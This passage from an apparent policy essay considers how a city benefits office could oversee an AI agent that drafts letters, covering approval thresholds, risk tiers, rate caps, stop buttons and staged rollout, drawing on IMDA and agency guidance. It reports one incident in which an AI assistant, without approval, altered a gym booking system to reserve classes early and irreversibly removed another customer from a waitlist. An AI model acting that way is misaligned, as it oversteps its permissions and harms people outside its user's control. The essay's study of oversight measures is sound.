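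Whether a clerk should approve every letter about missing papers depends on how long that takes and how much harm a mistake could do. If the office receives 200 applications a day and 80 are incomplete, a clerk who spends a minute on each letter needs an hour and 20 minutes. IMDA's list of actions for approval is a set of examples, so the city could instead approve a standard letter once and check a sample of those the agent sends. If the agent asks for a payslip the applicant has already sent, it wastes her time, but she can reply and say so. If the letter warns that her claim will lapse in 14 days, she could lose the benefit because of a mistake, so a clerk should approve it first.

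### Objections and replies

None of the three texts requires a person to approve every action in a long task, which nobody could do. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale, and the EU's oversight duty varies with the risk.

Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, decided how much its agent could do with internal IT requests by scoring them on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the simplest 60 per cent, such as password resets, once the user confirms its proposal. A reviewer audits a selection of these every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

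A benefits office has few cases as harmless as a password reset, so it would have to sort individual steps by risk instead of whole claims. But steps that look harmless separately can combine into a serious error. If the agent mislabels a payslip, it may report it as missing and then draft a refusal, and the caseworker sees only the refusal. The six agencies recommend that agents show where the main parts of their answers came from. A link from "no proof of income" to the list of uploaded files would give the caseworker a chance to find the payslip.

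**Stop and undo functions can fail.** In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a press report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. Without approval, the assistant changed the booking system so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. Because that customer was not the assistant's user, she could not have stopped it even if a stop button had existed.

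Staff may also press a stop button too late. If a faulty agent sends a letter to a different household every two seconds and a clerk needs five minutes to notice, 150 households will be affected. The six agencies recommend ways to return an agent to an earlier, reliable version, but doing so does not recall letters already sent.

The city should limit the damage a fault can do before anyone presses the button. The agencies recommend several overlapping safeguards, including limits on how much an agent can do in a given time. A cap of 20 letters an hour would keep the same fault to at most 20 households in those five minutes, and would hardly slow an office that sends 80 letters a day. IMDA advises blocking actions by default when the approval system fails or nobody is available to approve them. These limits can fail too, so the city should test them separately, as IMDA recommends for OpenClaw.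 It should also keep a list of everyone the agent has written to, so that staff can contact them after a fault.

**Strict limits on agents remove much of the benefit of using them.** The six agencies openly accept this loss when they put reversibility before efficiency, but the limits need not be permanent.

GovTech relaxed its limits on coding agents in stages. From October 2025, it offered them only to its own employees, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. During that phase, it set up central logging and tested its controls. By the time IMDA updated its framework, GovTech was beginning to extend the agents to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow. It had also given users the option to run agents in a sandbox where some commands no longer needed approval, which left people with fewer requests to read.

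A benefits office may have to expand its use of an agent more slowly than software developers do, because developers can test code before they release it. The office also needs a standard for deciding when to expand, but neither IMDA nor the six agencies give a maximum error rate. The city could require that the agent's drafts contain serious errors no more often than caseworkers' drafts on the same kinds of claim. It should set that standard before the trial begins, when nobody knows whether the agent will meet it.
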